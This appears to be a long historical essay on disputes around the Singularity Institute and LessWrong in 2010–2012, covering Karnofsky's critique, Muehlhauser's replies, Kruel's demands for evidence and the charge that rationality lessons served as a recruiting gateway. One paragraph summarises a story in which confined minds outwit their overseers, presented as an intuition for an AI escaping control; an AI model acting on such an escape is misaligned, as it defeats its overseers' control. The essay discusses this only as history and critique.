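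Karnofsky thought a mistaken belief in one's own rationality would do practical damage. When other people rejected its arguments, the institute could blame their poor reasoning instead of improving the arguments. It might hire and listen to only people who shared its assumptions. It would also put too much trust in untested theories. He believed several of these problems were already occurring.

LessWrong's readers had raised similar complaints a few months earlier. In *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director since November 2011, asked them why the institute struck people as arrogant. In the thread, he offered as accomplishments the Sequences and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very popular fan fiction about a Harry who thinks like a scientist. A reader answered that most people would see only some esoteric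 blog posts and a rewritten children's story. Several others asked for published mathematics. One long-standing donor said the shortage of papers was a main reason for wondering whether to keep giving. Another reader likened donating to the institute to donating to webcomics, as a way of paying Yudkowsky for entertaining writing.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never called himself a mathematical genius. He suspected that people made up a lot of the supposed arrogance because they are instinctively alarmed by anyone "trying to accomplish goals beyond your social status". He may have been right about some of them, but he was explaining an objection by a fault in the person making it, a habit of the institute that Karnofsky would soon complain about. His reply was also a weak answer to the readers who were asking for papers, since he could have met their objection by publishing some.

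By August 2012 Karnofsky's essay was the most upvoted post in LessWrong's history, according to a comment under *Self-skepticism* (2012), a post by the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz. Voters may have been rewarding the essay's care and politeness as much as its conclusion. But the essay advised them, on the institute's own site, not to donate to the institute, and their votes suggest that if the institute had been trying to produce loyal followers, it had little success.

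Swartz got a rougher response. He argued that the most rational people constantly try to prove themselves wrong, and an early version of his post apparently used the institute's FAQ as an example of the opposite. One commenter said they were "outright nauseated" by his reasoning. Others defended him, and he rewrote the post with a different example.

### Muehlhauser's case for building a movement first

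Muehlhauser had read Karnofsky's essay in draft and agreed with much of it. He answered it point by point in July 2012, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, and called the complaint about goals and activities "pretty easy to answer". He argued that a serious Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of clever, altruistic people worried about AI that was large enough to include a few exceptional mathematicians. The institute had had neither until very recently, and he said the way to get both was "mostly movement-building", by which he meant LessWrong, the Harry Potter story and the Singularity Summit.

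This is a good argument. The risk was decades away, hard to picture, and easy to confuse with science fiction or apocalyptic religion. Anyone able to do the research could earn more elsewhere or have a better career at a university. A charity with half a million dollars a year and a handful of staff could have assigned them all to theory and produced a few more papers, but ten years later it might have been no larger.

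Muehlhauser also described a division of labour with the Future of Humanity Institute. Oxford's name helped that institute publish papers and get academics to listen, while the Singularity Institute was free to do stranger things. He quoted the Oxford institute's director, Nick Bostrom, who thought the Singularity Institute might find it easier to hire people with unusual backgrounds and to do "grass-roots stuff like Less Wrong".

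One reader asked how a donor could know that the money wasn't just paying for a movement that led to no real progress. Someone replied that persuasion was closer to this charity's goal than to Oxfam's, because part of the institute's purpose was to talk people out of building dangerous AI. The first reader saw no evidence that anyone likely to build one had changed their plans. Another commenter thought the people to look for were younger ones who would have become AI researchers if they hadn't encountered the institute's ideas, but couldn't name any.

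Muehlhauser named two people whom the Summit had brought in: Tomer Kagan, a donor who joined the institute's board, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote papers on the Singularity. He also praised the Sequences as the best tool he knew for "creating aspiring rationalists", and the Harry Potter story as surprisingly good at attracting the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists. He thought the Sequences and the story had probably raised more awareness of AI risk than a set of clear academic papers would have, but he named nobody whom either had brought in. His argument justifies building a movement but offers little evidence that a rationality site was a good way to build one.

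In a comment under the *Reply*, Karnofsky accepted that his criticism had less force if the institute's mission was broad, but he would then expect more of the institute because it would be harder to assess. Donors can check whether a charity has worked out a piece of theory it promised, but they have little to check, and must rely on their opinion of the team, if it promises to reduce the risk from AI by whatever means seem best, currently community-building. He had enjoyed the Sequences, the Harry Potter story and the Summit, but did not find them sufficient.

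The institute could have answered much of this objection by telling Karnofsky how many LessWrong readers had become donors or researchers, and how much it had spent to reach them. He could then have judged the site as he would any other programme. Neither the plan nor the reply contains these figures.

### Whether rationality should lead to success

Muehlhauser argued that Karnofsky was using the wrong test when he pointed to the shortage of impressive achievements. Psychologists measure rationality by how well people avoid known errors of judgement, and by that measure it predicts success only weakly. Muehlhauser wrote that anyone who wanted to succeed more reliably should inherit a billion dollars or, second best, be born and raised with an excellent work ethic. Karnofsky answered that rationality was a strong predictor among people who already had an education and enough to live on, as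 most of the institute's supporters did. Muehlhauser replied that the people in those studies had been privileged Westerners.

A commenter suggested how both could be right. Psychologists' tests catch obvious mistakes, such as letting the spin of a wheel influence an estimate of how many African countries are in the United Nations. Few people's lives go badly because of such mistakes. The more important mistakes are practical. The commenter thought Karnofsky was unusually good at avoiding these, and that this partly explained why GiveWell had been more successful than the institute.

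Muehlhauser's defence weakens the case for the institute's own training. If the rationality that could be taught in 2012 made little difference to what people achieved, teaching it was unlikely to make them much better at solving the AI problem. Rationality courses could still attract suitable people and bring them together, but then their main value to the institute would be recruitment. Better training could solve this problem, and Muehlhauser hoped for it. When the staff discussed why they should help launch CFAR, one reason he gave was that they needed to "figure out how to create better rationalists than exist today".

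### What the institute conceded

The institute conceded the most about its own competence. In a comment under Karnofsky's essay, Muehlhauser listed what it had lacked before September 2011, including a strategic plan, a working donor database and proper bookkeeping. It had failed to notice a theft of $118,000 until the money was gone. He wrote that most of the remedies were in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, and that "a gap in general rationality", rather than a lack of money, had kept the institute from adopting many of them. When he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. In his formal reply, he maintained that the staff were generally more rational than most people but said that they, himself included, had often overestimated how rational they were.

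Yudkowsky tried to limit the damage in the discussion under Muehlhauser's reply, where he wrote that he had never claimed to be good at managing people, and that choosing good mathematical problems was a different skill. He added that anyone whom his writings had not convinced that he had this second skill should probably fund CFAR instead. The distinction is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because the institute's supporters had been claiming general rationality, which ought to help with running a charity as well as with mathematics. A commenter also objected, much as Karnofsky had, that being a very good art critic does not make someone a good artist.

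Muehlhauser's admission that the institute's arguments were often vague was more damaging to the original plan. He wrote that before September 2011, anyone who wanted the basics of AI risk in plain language had to read either the Sequences, which ran to more than a million words, or an academic book chapter. Yudkowsky had concluded years earlier that people did not follow his case because they lacked grounding in how to think, but Karnofsky had that grounding and was still unconvinced. People had also lacked a clear statement of the case, and writing one would have been far quicker than training a community of readers.

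Muehlhauser never conceded that the years of movement-building had been a mistake, but he did want them to end. Within a week of his reply, he published *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012). He wrote that supporters were "understandably" anxious to see a shift from movement-building to Friendly AI research, and that he had been fighting for this shift since he became director. He reported that the institute had achieved all five of its goals for LessWrong and the rationality community. It had also hired more researchers and was publishing more papers, but it had done little to estimate the level of AI risk, and he had never expected it to be solving the open problems in Friendly AI by the end of 2012. He said the institute was a bit behind where he had hoped, largely because "we've poured so much into launching CFAR". Moving the rationality training to CFAR had therefore taken time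 from AI, at least that year.

The movement had probably not become large enough to pay for the team Muehlhauser wanted. In early 2011 the institute told Karnofsky that it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, less than the few million a year that Muehlhauser thought necessary. In July 2012 he still described fundraising as a challenge. The institute seems to have changed direction more because of pressure from donors and his own view of its purpose than because recruiting seemed finished.

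One donor was more patient, commenting under *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* that movement-building was still very important because the institute had to find and fund more researchers. The donor thought a series of posts on the open problems in Friendly AI would be a good way to do it. Muehlhauser had promised that Yudkowsky would start such a series in late August. In late September, a reader asked whether it was still coming.

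## Members who wanted rationality without the AI focus

One commenter on Karnofsky's 2012 essay said it could not have persuaded anybody, because everyone should already have known that donating to the institute was a bad idea. Another reader replied that the essay had been very persuasive. This reader came to LessWrong mainly for the cognitive science and philosophy, had no coherent opinion of the institute, and certainly hadn't known that donating to it was a mistake: "In fact, I had often heard the opposite here."

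Someone who mostly skipped the AI posts had still picked up the advice to donate. Other members knew the institute's arguments and did not believe them, and some thought the AI discussion was driving people away from a useful site about reasoning. The same person might make several of these complaints at once, but they need to be considered separately because the doubts of someone who has studied the institute's case may be evidence against it, whereas a reader's boredom with AI is not.

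### Readers who came for something else

In the comments on Jonah Sinick's *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), one regular was thinking of leaving for somewhere with more mathematics. They were "not really interested in" the Singularity, existential risk or Friendly AI, or in cognitive biases or decision theory. They valued good conversation with people who liked game theory and computability theory. A newer member used LessWrong as "a fun forum" for discussing all sorts of topics with very clever people. Neither had come for the institute's cause, or particularly to become more rational, and removing the AI posts would not have made the site much more useful to them.

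A volunteer for Wikimedia, the charity behind Wikipedia, called LessWrong's motto about refining human rationality a "killer mission statement" and thought every contributor should live by it. The volunteer found posts about the institute tolerable, like the fundraising banners on Wikipedia, but had told Anna Salamon at a London meetup that the site and the institute would have to separate eventually. The comparison is generous to the institute, because Wikipedia's banners raise money to run Wikipedia, while LessWrong readers' donations to the institute mostly paid for things other than LessWrong.

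Some people wanted more about AI, including a newcomer who begged Yudkowsky in February 2009 to bring back the AI posts. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* noticed the institute's name on Overcoming Bias around the start of 2007, but became interested in its work only because Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning were so clear. The commenter wrote of Yudkowsky, "This was clearly somebody who knew how to think."

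### Kruel's request for evidence

The longest argument between the institute's supporters and its doubters began in August 2010, when Alexander Kruel, a reader in Germany who used the name XiXiDu, posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010). Kruel could follow much of the reasoning on LessWrong but could not tell whether it had any basis. To him it looked like a complicated set of estimates supported only by one another. No outside experts had checked the institute's claims, yet people were giving it considerable sums.

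He also asked why so few well-informed people were raising the alarm. Vernor Vinge and Robin Hanson had thought about machine intelligence for years, but neither was giving everything he had to the institute. In the comments, Kruel compared the case to a warning that a particle collider might destroy the universe. He said he would want to hear from experts with no connection to the person giving the warning, however coherent the argument was.

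Kruel wanted the institute to list its main propositions, cite independent work in support of each, and show how someone there had derived a probability from them. He asked, "Where are the formulas? What are the variables?" He was already a donor, and he linked people to Yudkowsky's writing almost every day. When he tried to interest academics in LessWrong, they told him they had skimmed it and found arguments without references.

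Yudkowsky was busy preparing for that year's Singularity Summit and asked other readers to find the links, but he answered Kruel point by point. He said donors should shut up and multiply, and give wherever the next dollar does the most good. He thought they should account for any doubts in the probability they assigned, rather than suspend judgement. He referred Kruel to the debate with Hanson for the claim that AI would improve itself rapidly. He considered peer review unlikely because scientists would gain no prestige from working through very long arguments by outsiders. He said that if Kruel read enough, he would sense that the reasoning was better than anything he had seen before, or follow it well enough to stop worrying about who disagreed, "or, well, you won't".

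The advice about doubt is ordinary decision theory, but it only helps a donor who has a probability to use in the calculation, and Kruel was asking where to get one.

A user called gwern asked Kruel what he would accept as evidence that machines could be much cleverer than people, and offered the example of the chess program Rybka, whose rating was more than 400 points above Garry Kasparov's best. Kruel said this was much closer to what he wanted than anything else in the thread, but he thought skill at chess was weak evidence for a machine that could overpower humanity. Another user reported that the philosopher Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at "somewhat more than one-half". Chalmers had kept quiet about the subject until he spoke at the Summit, and he described a stigma around it. The stigma partly explains the experts' silence, though Kruel pointed out that it still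 did not show how anyone had arrived at the estimates.

A donor called Rain earned 52 points for a list of personal reasons for supporting the institute. Rain supplied more than 3 per cent of the institute's annual operating costs but thought it "very likely" that the institute would fail in every way. Rain had chosen it after "a long process of elimination", since hardly anyone else was working on the problem. This is a good reason for someone who already fears AI to choose the institute over other charities, but it isn't evidence that the fear is justified.

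### When "read the Sequences" is a fair reply

The most common reply to Kruel was that he had not done the reading. One commenter wondered whether his post amounted to more than "I can't be bothered to read the Sequences". This criticism was partly fair. Kruel had written about "exponential" and "evolving" AI, and Yudkowsky pointed out that the institute rejected both ideas. It expected progress faster than exponential, and natural selection had nothing to do with it. Kruel had also asked about grey goo, the idea of tiny self-copying machines that consume everything, which was not the institute's main worry. Referring him to the Hanson debate was a good answer, because it dealt with the step he doubted. He had never come across it and was delighted to learn of it.

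Sending him to the Sequences as a whole was less reasonable. Their million words take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and only part of that is about AI. The user HughRistik argued that anyone who asks for money has to justify the request at several levels of detail, even if that means a lot of repetition. A charity appealing to the public can't expect donors to spend two weeks on background reading first, the way a researcher explaining a theory can expect colleagues to.

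The reply becomes immune to criticism when the person giving it treats disagreement as proof that the reader has not understood. Yudkowsky came close to this in the same thread. Kruel had used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics as an example. It holds that all possible outcomes of a quantum event happen, each in its own branch of reality, and Yudkowsky had defended it at length in the Sequences. Yudkowsky wrote that if Kruel had read those essays and still couldn't see that many worlds was "obviously true", then Kruel's real question was what someone without enough "g-factor", or general intelligence, ought to believe about the institute.

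On this view, a doubter has either not read the essays or is not clever enough to understand them. Several commenters noticed that Yudkowsky had left out the possibility that the essays were wrong, or that they were right but should not convince a layman. One called the remark rude and described a person with very high test scores who had encountered the arguments and still preferred a rival interpretation. A reader who found the essays convincing still defended those who didn't, because many things that seem obvious turn out to be false. Another said that Yudkowsky could have supported his case with completely made-up claims and "I'd have no way to tell". Mitchell Porter, a user who may have been mistaken but had certainly engaged with the subject, argued that many worlds conflicts with relativity, because splitting the universe into branches requires a single universal time. Others replied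 that he had misunderstood the splitting, and they debated the point in technical detail.

Hanson, who argued the other side of the 2008 debate, knew the arguments about AI as well as anybody. He shared the institute's general concern and thought the danger deserved work, but he considered its central scenario improbable. Carl Shulman reported in Kruel's thread that Hanson gave about a 1 per cent chance to a small group's AI growing very quickly and taking over the world. Hanson's figure for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way was somewhere between 1 and 50 per cent. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether he thought Hanson was stupid too, he said it would "start to become a serious possibility" if Hanson had not been convinced of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

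One commenter described a person who reads all of LessWrong, wants to benefit humanity, and still sees no reason to support the institute. The commenter argued that either this person lacks the intelligence to understand or the site has failed to convey its most important message, and that the institute should "listen to the people who have read Less Wrong and disagree" to find out which.

Even a count of such people would have needed care, because readers who agree are more likely to keep reading. Suppose 1,000 people began the Sequences and half of them found the early material on AI convincing. If 200 of the convinced finished but only 20 of the unconvinced did, 91 per cent of those who finished would agree with the author. The percentage would be that high because most of the sceptics had stopped reading, so it would not show that reading the whole thing changes people's minds.

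### Whether the AI talk drove people away

A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* complained that too little of the newer writing was about the art of rationality promised in the site's header. Posts kept returning to AI, evolutionary psychology, Newcomb-like puzzles and cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Another commenter replied that strange subjects were part of the training, because people tend to dismiss an idea when it sounds absurd, and discussing cryonics teaches them to look at the reasons first. The same commenter admitted that LessWrong returned to a few favourite topics too often, which might put off newcomers.

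The complaining reader reasonably replied that to teach people not to trust their sense of the absurd, a teacher should use ideas that sound ridiculous but have plenty of data behind them, so that students can check that their first reaction was wrong. Nobody can yet do that check for the Singularity, so a student who ends up believing in it may have overcome a bias or merely swapped one guess for another.

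Sinick himself, a graduate student in pure mathematics who posted as multifoliaterose, wanted more people to take existential risk seriously and worried that Yudkowsky was putting them off. Most of the clever people he knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. Sinick explained this with Scott Alexander's idea that the mind keeps a running score for everything, like LessWrong's karma. People who hear an outlandish claim lower their score for the speaker and then for the speaker's cause. Sinick's example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, a colleague would have the job of "recognizing another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up".

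Sinick concluded that donating to the institute probably did more harm than good, and advised people not to donate until its staff became more careful. Shulman thought the institute's effect on the reputation of existential risk was positive overall. Neither offered any measurement, and Sinick's sample was his own acquaintances, many of them presumably mathematicians. Sinick objected to how Yudkowsky talked, not to the amount of AI on the site, and would have liked the subject to reach more people.

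Others worried about LessWrong itself. The newer member who enjoyed it as a forum was open to odd ideas and already believed that the risks from technology deserved much more attention, so should have been easy to win over. But this member kept running into "red flags" that would drive away a good audience. The worst was a recent affair in which Yudkowsky deleted a post by a user called Roko, who had speculated about how a future AI might treat people who failed to help create it. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in capital letters, and Roko left. The member wrote that an outsider who heard about this would reasonably suspect "some loony cult thing". Another commenter doubted that most people at the Singularity Summit had even heard of the deletion.

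Sinick had taken his concerns to Michael Vassar, the institute's president. As Sinick understood him, Vassar believed that anyone put off by remarks like Yudkowsky's was too irrational to be much use. A commenter made a milder argument, preferring a few really good rationalists as allies to many mediocre ones who would think "oh, cool" and do nothing. That may be the right approach to hiring researchers, but the institute also needed donors, and Yudkowsky had wanted LessWrong to have a general audience. A mathematician who left the site over a boast about saving the planet would never get to judge its lessons on probability.

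*How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, a later post on the site, treated the reputations of the Singularity Institute and LessWrong as one. The post urged LessWrong to prepare in case someone influential tried to damage it, and said that getting people to read the Sequences and raising money, among other things, depended on a good reputation. Members who wanted a separation also had this shared reputation in mind, because it meant that a reader's opinion of the AI work would affect how they saw the lessons on reasoning.

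### Whether the site made anyone more effective

In a September 2010 post called "Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction", Patri Friedman, co-founder of an institute that promotes floating cities, argued that reading LessWrong felt like self-improvement but mostly wasn't. People get better at things by practising them deliberately and checking the results, he argued, while a blog gives them a stream of interesting reading that tempts anyone with work to avoid. His complaint had little to do with AI, and deleting every post about the Singularity would not have resolved it.

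Salamon answered Friedman in November in "Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn't) help". She had met a man who wanted to do something useful for humanity's future and had blocked LessWrong on his computer after reading Friedman. She agreed with Friedman about skills with quick feedback, such as sculpting, which she thought people should learn by sculpting a lot and copying good sculptors. But she argued that careful reasoning matters more when feedback is slow or missing, as it was for this man, because nobody learns by trial and error how to prevent an extinction.

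Her distinction is sensible, but it implies that readers with everyday ambitions may be better off elsewhere. She thought LessWrong best suited goals with high stakes and mistakes that are hard to notice, which closely described the institute's goals. A member who had come to get more done at work could fully agree with the Sequences and still find that the site had little more to offer.

### How the site received its critics

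LessWrong's users voted Kruel's post up and wrote more than 600 comments under it. Several thought it badly written but upvoted it because they wanted the discussion or hoped to draw a reply from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was annoyed and asked people to stop upvoting posts that weren't good and to write their own versions instead. One commenter suspected that some users would vote for anything that went against the site's consensus, unless it was laughably bad. Another thought that many members shared Kruel's doubts but had kept quiet for fear of ridicule, and that, judging by the tone of the replies, they "may have been right to worry".

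Yudkowsky had taken Kruel for a "noisemaker" who would never change his mind enough to start "pitching in". Kruel, who had mentioned his donations in the post, asked whether donating and promoting the institute all over the web counted. Yudkowsky apologised, and said that a post like this "gets a lot more consideration" when he knows it comes from a person who actually helps. Donations are a poor way to choose which critics to answer, because the people with the strongest reasons to doubt the institute are the least likely to have given it money. A donation does show sincerity, though, and a busy man needs some way to choose. One critic argued that the staff habitually dismissed objections whenever they doubted the objector, and would end up hearing mostly from people who agreed with them.

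Readers voted fairly favorably on later dissenting posts. Within a week of his first post, Sinick published three more, on other existential risks, self-doubt and the institute's accountability, which have 40, 28 and 20 points. Kruel's November list of what he would like the institute to publish has 36. These totals include any votes cast in later years, so they only roughly show the mood of 2010, but a community that wanted to silence its critics could easily have pushed all four posts below zero. Individual comments sometimes did worse. The critic who complained about the staff's habits had just seen another comment fall to minus three and disappear from view.

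LessWrong users argued on the site about whether it was a cult. One commenter decided from two published checklists that it probably qualified, partly because members often considered anyone who still disagreed after reading the Sequences "too stupid to understand them". Another, using the same lists, found that only one of the sociologist Eileen Barker's six signs, single-minded pursuit of a goal, applied strongly. A third was encouraged that as soon as one person criticised the site, other critics came "out of the woodwork". Roko's deleted post is the clearest evidence to the contrary. Users could say that the institute was wrong, badly run or a waste of money, but Yudkowsky would not let them discuss one speculation about AI.

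Sinick came to think he had handled the argument badly. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, posted in October 2010, he wrote that his criticisms were sincere but that the series had in a sense failed. He had lectured the institute about public relations without thinking enough about how its supporters would react to his own posts. The piece has 50 points, more than any of the three follow-ups. In 2014 he added a note to *Existential Risk and Public Relations* saying he had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. He still considered his concerns legitimate, though less important than he had believed.

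Kruel announced partway through his own thread that he would stop commenting for at least the rest of 2010. He soon returned, and attributed this to a change of mind or "a lack of self-control". By August 2012 he had added a link at the bottom of the original post to an index of his many criticisms of the institute and LessWrong.

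## The charge that rationality was a gateway to the AI mission

Readers who had tired of the AI posts saw them as an intrusion on a site about reasoning. Other critics thought the AI mission was the site's purpose, and that the lessons on reasoning were meant to win over people who would have laughed at the mission if they had heard about it first.

The strongest version of this charge combines four claims: the institute expected to find recruits on LessWrong, it chose what to teach with recruits in mind, it did not tell newcomers this, and the readers who took up the AI cause did so mainly because they had spent months among believers and felt loyal to their teacher, rather than because they had weighed the argument. This version doesn't require anyone to have lied or any lesson to be false.

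### From a blog comment to academic papers

The suspicion is older than LessWrong. In 2008, a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay "Something to Protect" was uneasy about what seemed to be a recruiting mechanism. Yudkowsky had left his own cause out of the essay, but the worry is understandable, because anyone who accepted his argument that people need a great cause to think clearly would start looking for one, and he had one to offer.

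Two years later the novelist Greg Egan satirized a similar suspicion. RationalWiki's article *LessWrong* describes a character in his *Zendegi* (2010) who boasts of his IQ and promotes a blog called Overpowering Falsehood, "the number one site for rational thinking about the future". Also in the novel, the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project persuades a billionaire to donate his fortune in the hope that a godlike machine will make him immortal. The billionaire dies disappointed, and the project spends five billion dollars on salaries and "empty verbiage".

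The charge reached a general audience in July 2012, when the New York Observer ran *Faith, Hope, and Singularity*, a cover story about LessWrong's New York circle. The story suggested that the rationalist label made a "doomsday cult" harder to dismiss. RationalWiki quotes a press report, apparently the same story, on Michael Vassar, who had stepped down as the institute's president that January. According to the reporter, Vassar admitted that the institute had "learned to hide some of its more radical ideas" and to emphasise rationality instead.

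LessWrong's users disagreed about how fair the story was. The user who started the discussion *Article about LW: Faith, Hope, and Singularity* did not recognise the Toronto and Waterloo groups in it. Another felt the same about the London and Edinburgh groups, but thought the story was close to how a tabloid would portray the Berkeley group. One commenter complained that the reporter had attended a private party without saying she was a reporter. Another was impressed that almost nothing in the piece was false.

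Some critics attacked the mission without addressing rationality. *Singularity Institute and Google: what are their plans?* (2013), a post on the blog mathbabe, said it did not mean to call the institute a cult, then added that Luke Muehlhauser made the case better by publishing things with titles like "So You Want to Save the World". That jibe does not depend on the institute having taught anyone about bias, whereas the gateway charge is about how people came to the mission.

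The bluntest version of the charge comes from RationalWiki, a volunteer-written site that criticises pseudoscience and fringe beliefs. Its contributors call LessWrong an essentially transhumanist community, meaning one that hopes to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans far beyond the ordinary. They say it emphasised rationality to attract people who might otherwise be sceptical of "apocalyptic AI". But they also report that most of the original users came from communities already interested in transhumanism, including two sets of mailing lists and Overcoming Bias, so these users hardly needed to be drawn in through rationality. The charge better fits the years after 2010, when many newcomers arrived through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story.

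### What later scholars say about LessWrong

Most of the later scholarship is about other movements, and critics sometimes stretch it to cover LessWrong. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, Gleiberman (2023) analysed 4,836 documents from effective altruism, which encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Gleiberman argued that the movement presented itself to the public as a campaign against global poverty, while its leaders cared most about AI and other existential risks. In this account, vague phrases such as "doing good" covered both causes and formed a "credibility bridge" that led recruits by small steps from the uncontroversial cause to the radical one.

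This resembles the charge against LessWrong, with poverty in place of rationality. But in Gleiberman's account, LessWrong is one of the online communities from which effective altruism grew. It is also one of three forums where Gleiberman looked for what committed members said to one another, and the study uses 242 items from it. So Gleiberman treats LessWrong as a place where insiders talked frankly, whereas in the gateway charge it is the respectable front. A site can be both if newcomers read the front page and regulars read the comments, but then the newcomers who are supposed to be deceived can reach the frank discussion with one click.

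Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how people concerned about AI risk formed a single community with shared values and methods. They count web forums and career advice among the ways this community grows. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, finds the forums, and chooses a career in AI because of them. The student arrives wanting to do good and starts reading about AI almost at once, so the example shows how a forum can recruit people but includes no rationality lessons that could disguise the recruitment.

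*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes LessWrong as one of many hubs in a culture that discusses runaway AI, and cites earlier work on the "implicitly religious" thought experiments that came out of it. The paper does not settle how people there came to their beliefs. In *The AI Does Not Hate You*, a book about the community, the science writer Tom Chivers takes seriously both the possibility that the rationalists are a doomsday cult and the possibility that they are right. He talked to many of its leading figures in person, according to *Book Review*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Yudkowsky apparently agreed to answer only technical questions, over Skype.

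### The institute wanted recruits

Yudkowsky said in 2009 that the institute expected recruits, and the institute said so again in its 2011 plan. RationalWiki's contributors call LessWrong a key venue for recruitment, citing the institute's own list of achievements.

The hope is ordinary. A university that puts lectures online for free expects some viewers to apply, and few people think worse of the lectures for it. People would have reason to complain if the university changed the lectures to attract more applicants, or pretended that it wasn't looking for any.

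Critics have also looked for evidence that Yudkowsky valued the site only for its recruits. RationalWiki quotes him as calling something important and interesting "in proportion to how much it helps construct a Friendly AI", and takes him to mean LessWrong, but prints only that fragment. A clearer remark dates from 2013, when Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that he considered the parts of effective altruism unrelated to existential risk important only insofar as they raised visibility and eventually got more people involved in "the actual plot". The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt quotes the remark in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*.

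The remark shows that he could regard a worthy activity purely as a source of recruits. He was not talking about rationality, though, and in 2009 he had insisted that a teacher must care about the rationalist community for its own sake. His statement about rationality is credible only if he felt differently about that subject, which is plausible because he had spent years writing about it.

### Which lessons lead towards AI

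Yudkowsky's defenders agree that AI shaped what he taught. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, an exchange with the journalist Cade Metz, one of them suggests that Yudkowsky had to "back up" and write the Sequences because most people first reacted to his ideas about AI by comparing them to a religion. The defender thinks that reaction was wrong. On this account, the Sequences are prerequisites for understanding his ideas about AI. A physics teacher may similarly spend a year on mathematics before teaching relativity, and that purpose doesn't make the mathematics any less true.

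Some of the essays fit this description closely. In "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism" (2007), Yudkowsky wrote about biologists who had expected animals to limit their own breeding for the good of the group. An experimenter then tried to breed this restraint into beetles by repeatedly selecting the groups with the fewest adults. The beetles evolved to eat eggs and larvae instead of limiting their breeding. The biology is real, and the story is a good warning against wishful thinking. It also teaches readers that a process that selects for a goal may reach it in a way no human would have chosen, which is one of the main reasons to fear a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals.

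"That Alien Message" (2008), which belongs with the essays on quantum physics, goes further. In the story, humanity discovers that it lives inside a simulation run by slow and rather dim beings. It uses very little evidence to work out how their world operates, then outwits them. Readers spend most of the story on the side of the clever, confined humans, so when Yudkowsky turns to AI they already know how such an escape might feel to the one escaping.

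Other lessons have no particular connection with AI and are just as useful to someone who thinks it is harmless. RationalWiki's contributors praise the exercise of banning a disputed word and making everyone say what they mean without it. They also like the warning against treating arguments as soldiers, which means defending every argument on one's own side, however stupid.

A few of the lessons would make recruitment harder. Readers who learned about the conjunction fallacy could use it to question the case for AI risk, which has many steps. They were also warned about the "affective death spiral", Yudkowsky's name for what happens when praise for something leads to more praise until nobody can criticise it. His essay "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult" argues that groups with a mission slide towards cultish behaviour unless their members keep working against it. Someone designing a course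 to produce devoted followers would probably leave that out. A critic could reply that warning people about cults is a clever way to seem safe. But if lessons that help the institute count as recruitment and lessons that hurt it count as camouflage, then nothing in the lessons could count as evidence against the charge.

A fairer test would compare the Sequences with books by people who weren't recruiting for an AI project. RationalWiki's contributors say the essays on bias cover the same ideas as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work, and recommend reading him, Jonathan Baron or Nassim Nicholas Taleb instead. For quantum physics they recommend David Deutsch, who also defends the many-worlds interpretation. The overlap is large, so AI can't explain why Yudkowsky taught most of what he did about bias. The contributors also note that Kahneman, Baron and Taleb don't discuss the dangers of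 godlike machines. The material that sets the Sequences apart is largely about strange minds, machine goals and enormous stakes, and the charge that Yudkowsky shaped the Sequences to attract recruits is most believable for that material.

Yudkowsky can also seem to have applied his own lessons selectively. In 2007 he taught readers to estimate how long a project will take from how long similar projects took, and to ignore the feeling that theirs is special. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson took the same approach to AI. He compared it with earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry, and concluded that one small project was unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the method works for familiar tasks but fails for something as new as a self-improving machine.

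He may have been right, because there are very few past cases to compare. But he made an exception for his own cause to a rule he had taught others to follow even when their case felt exceptional. To his credit, he argued this publicly with a capable opponent, so readers could see both sides.

### What newcomers could find out

"They didn't tell people" could mean that the institute hid its interest in AI, its control of the site, or its hope of finding recruits there. A reader could have learned about these from several places.

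| When | Where | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky's essays on Overcoming Bias | He hoped to recruit some of the rationalists he trained |
| March 2009 | LessWrong's About page | The Future of Humanity Institute was behind the site, and the Singularity was off limits until May |
| 29 March 2009 | Yudkowsky's common-interest essay on LessWrong | The institute had turned to creating rationalists after years of getting bogged down |
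| 2009 tax year | The institute's tax return | LessWrong introduced ideas relevant to philanthropy and to making AI safe |
| August 2011 | The institute's strategic plan | It wanted to find supporters and staff through the site |
| September 2011 | LessWrong's About page | Both institutes were "associated with" the site |

The frankest short description of LessWrong's role is in the institute's tax return. According to RationalWiki's quotation, the institute told the American tax authorities that LessWrong introduced issues of bias and rationality "relevant for careful thinking about optimal philanthropy" and also relevant to many of the problems people must solve before they create a powerful AI that is provably friendly to humans. The institute had a reason to stress AI there, because a charity has to connect its activities to its official purpose on such a form. But it could have put the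 same sentence on the About page, where a newcomer might have read it.

Regular readers in early 2009 could not reasonably claim that the plan was secret, because Yudkowsky had announced it under his own name on the blog that supplied many of LessWrong's first users. But someone who arrived from a search engine in 2010 had to find the right essay among hundreds to learn that the site's founder hoped to recruit them. The About page credited only an Oxford research centre, and the FAQ gave AI no special prominence. By late 2011 newcomers could see the institute's name, but the phrase "associated with" understated its role, since the institute had the final say.

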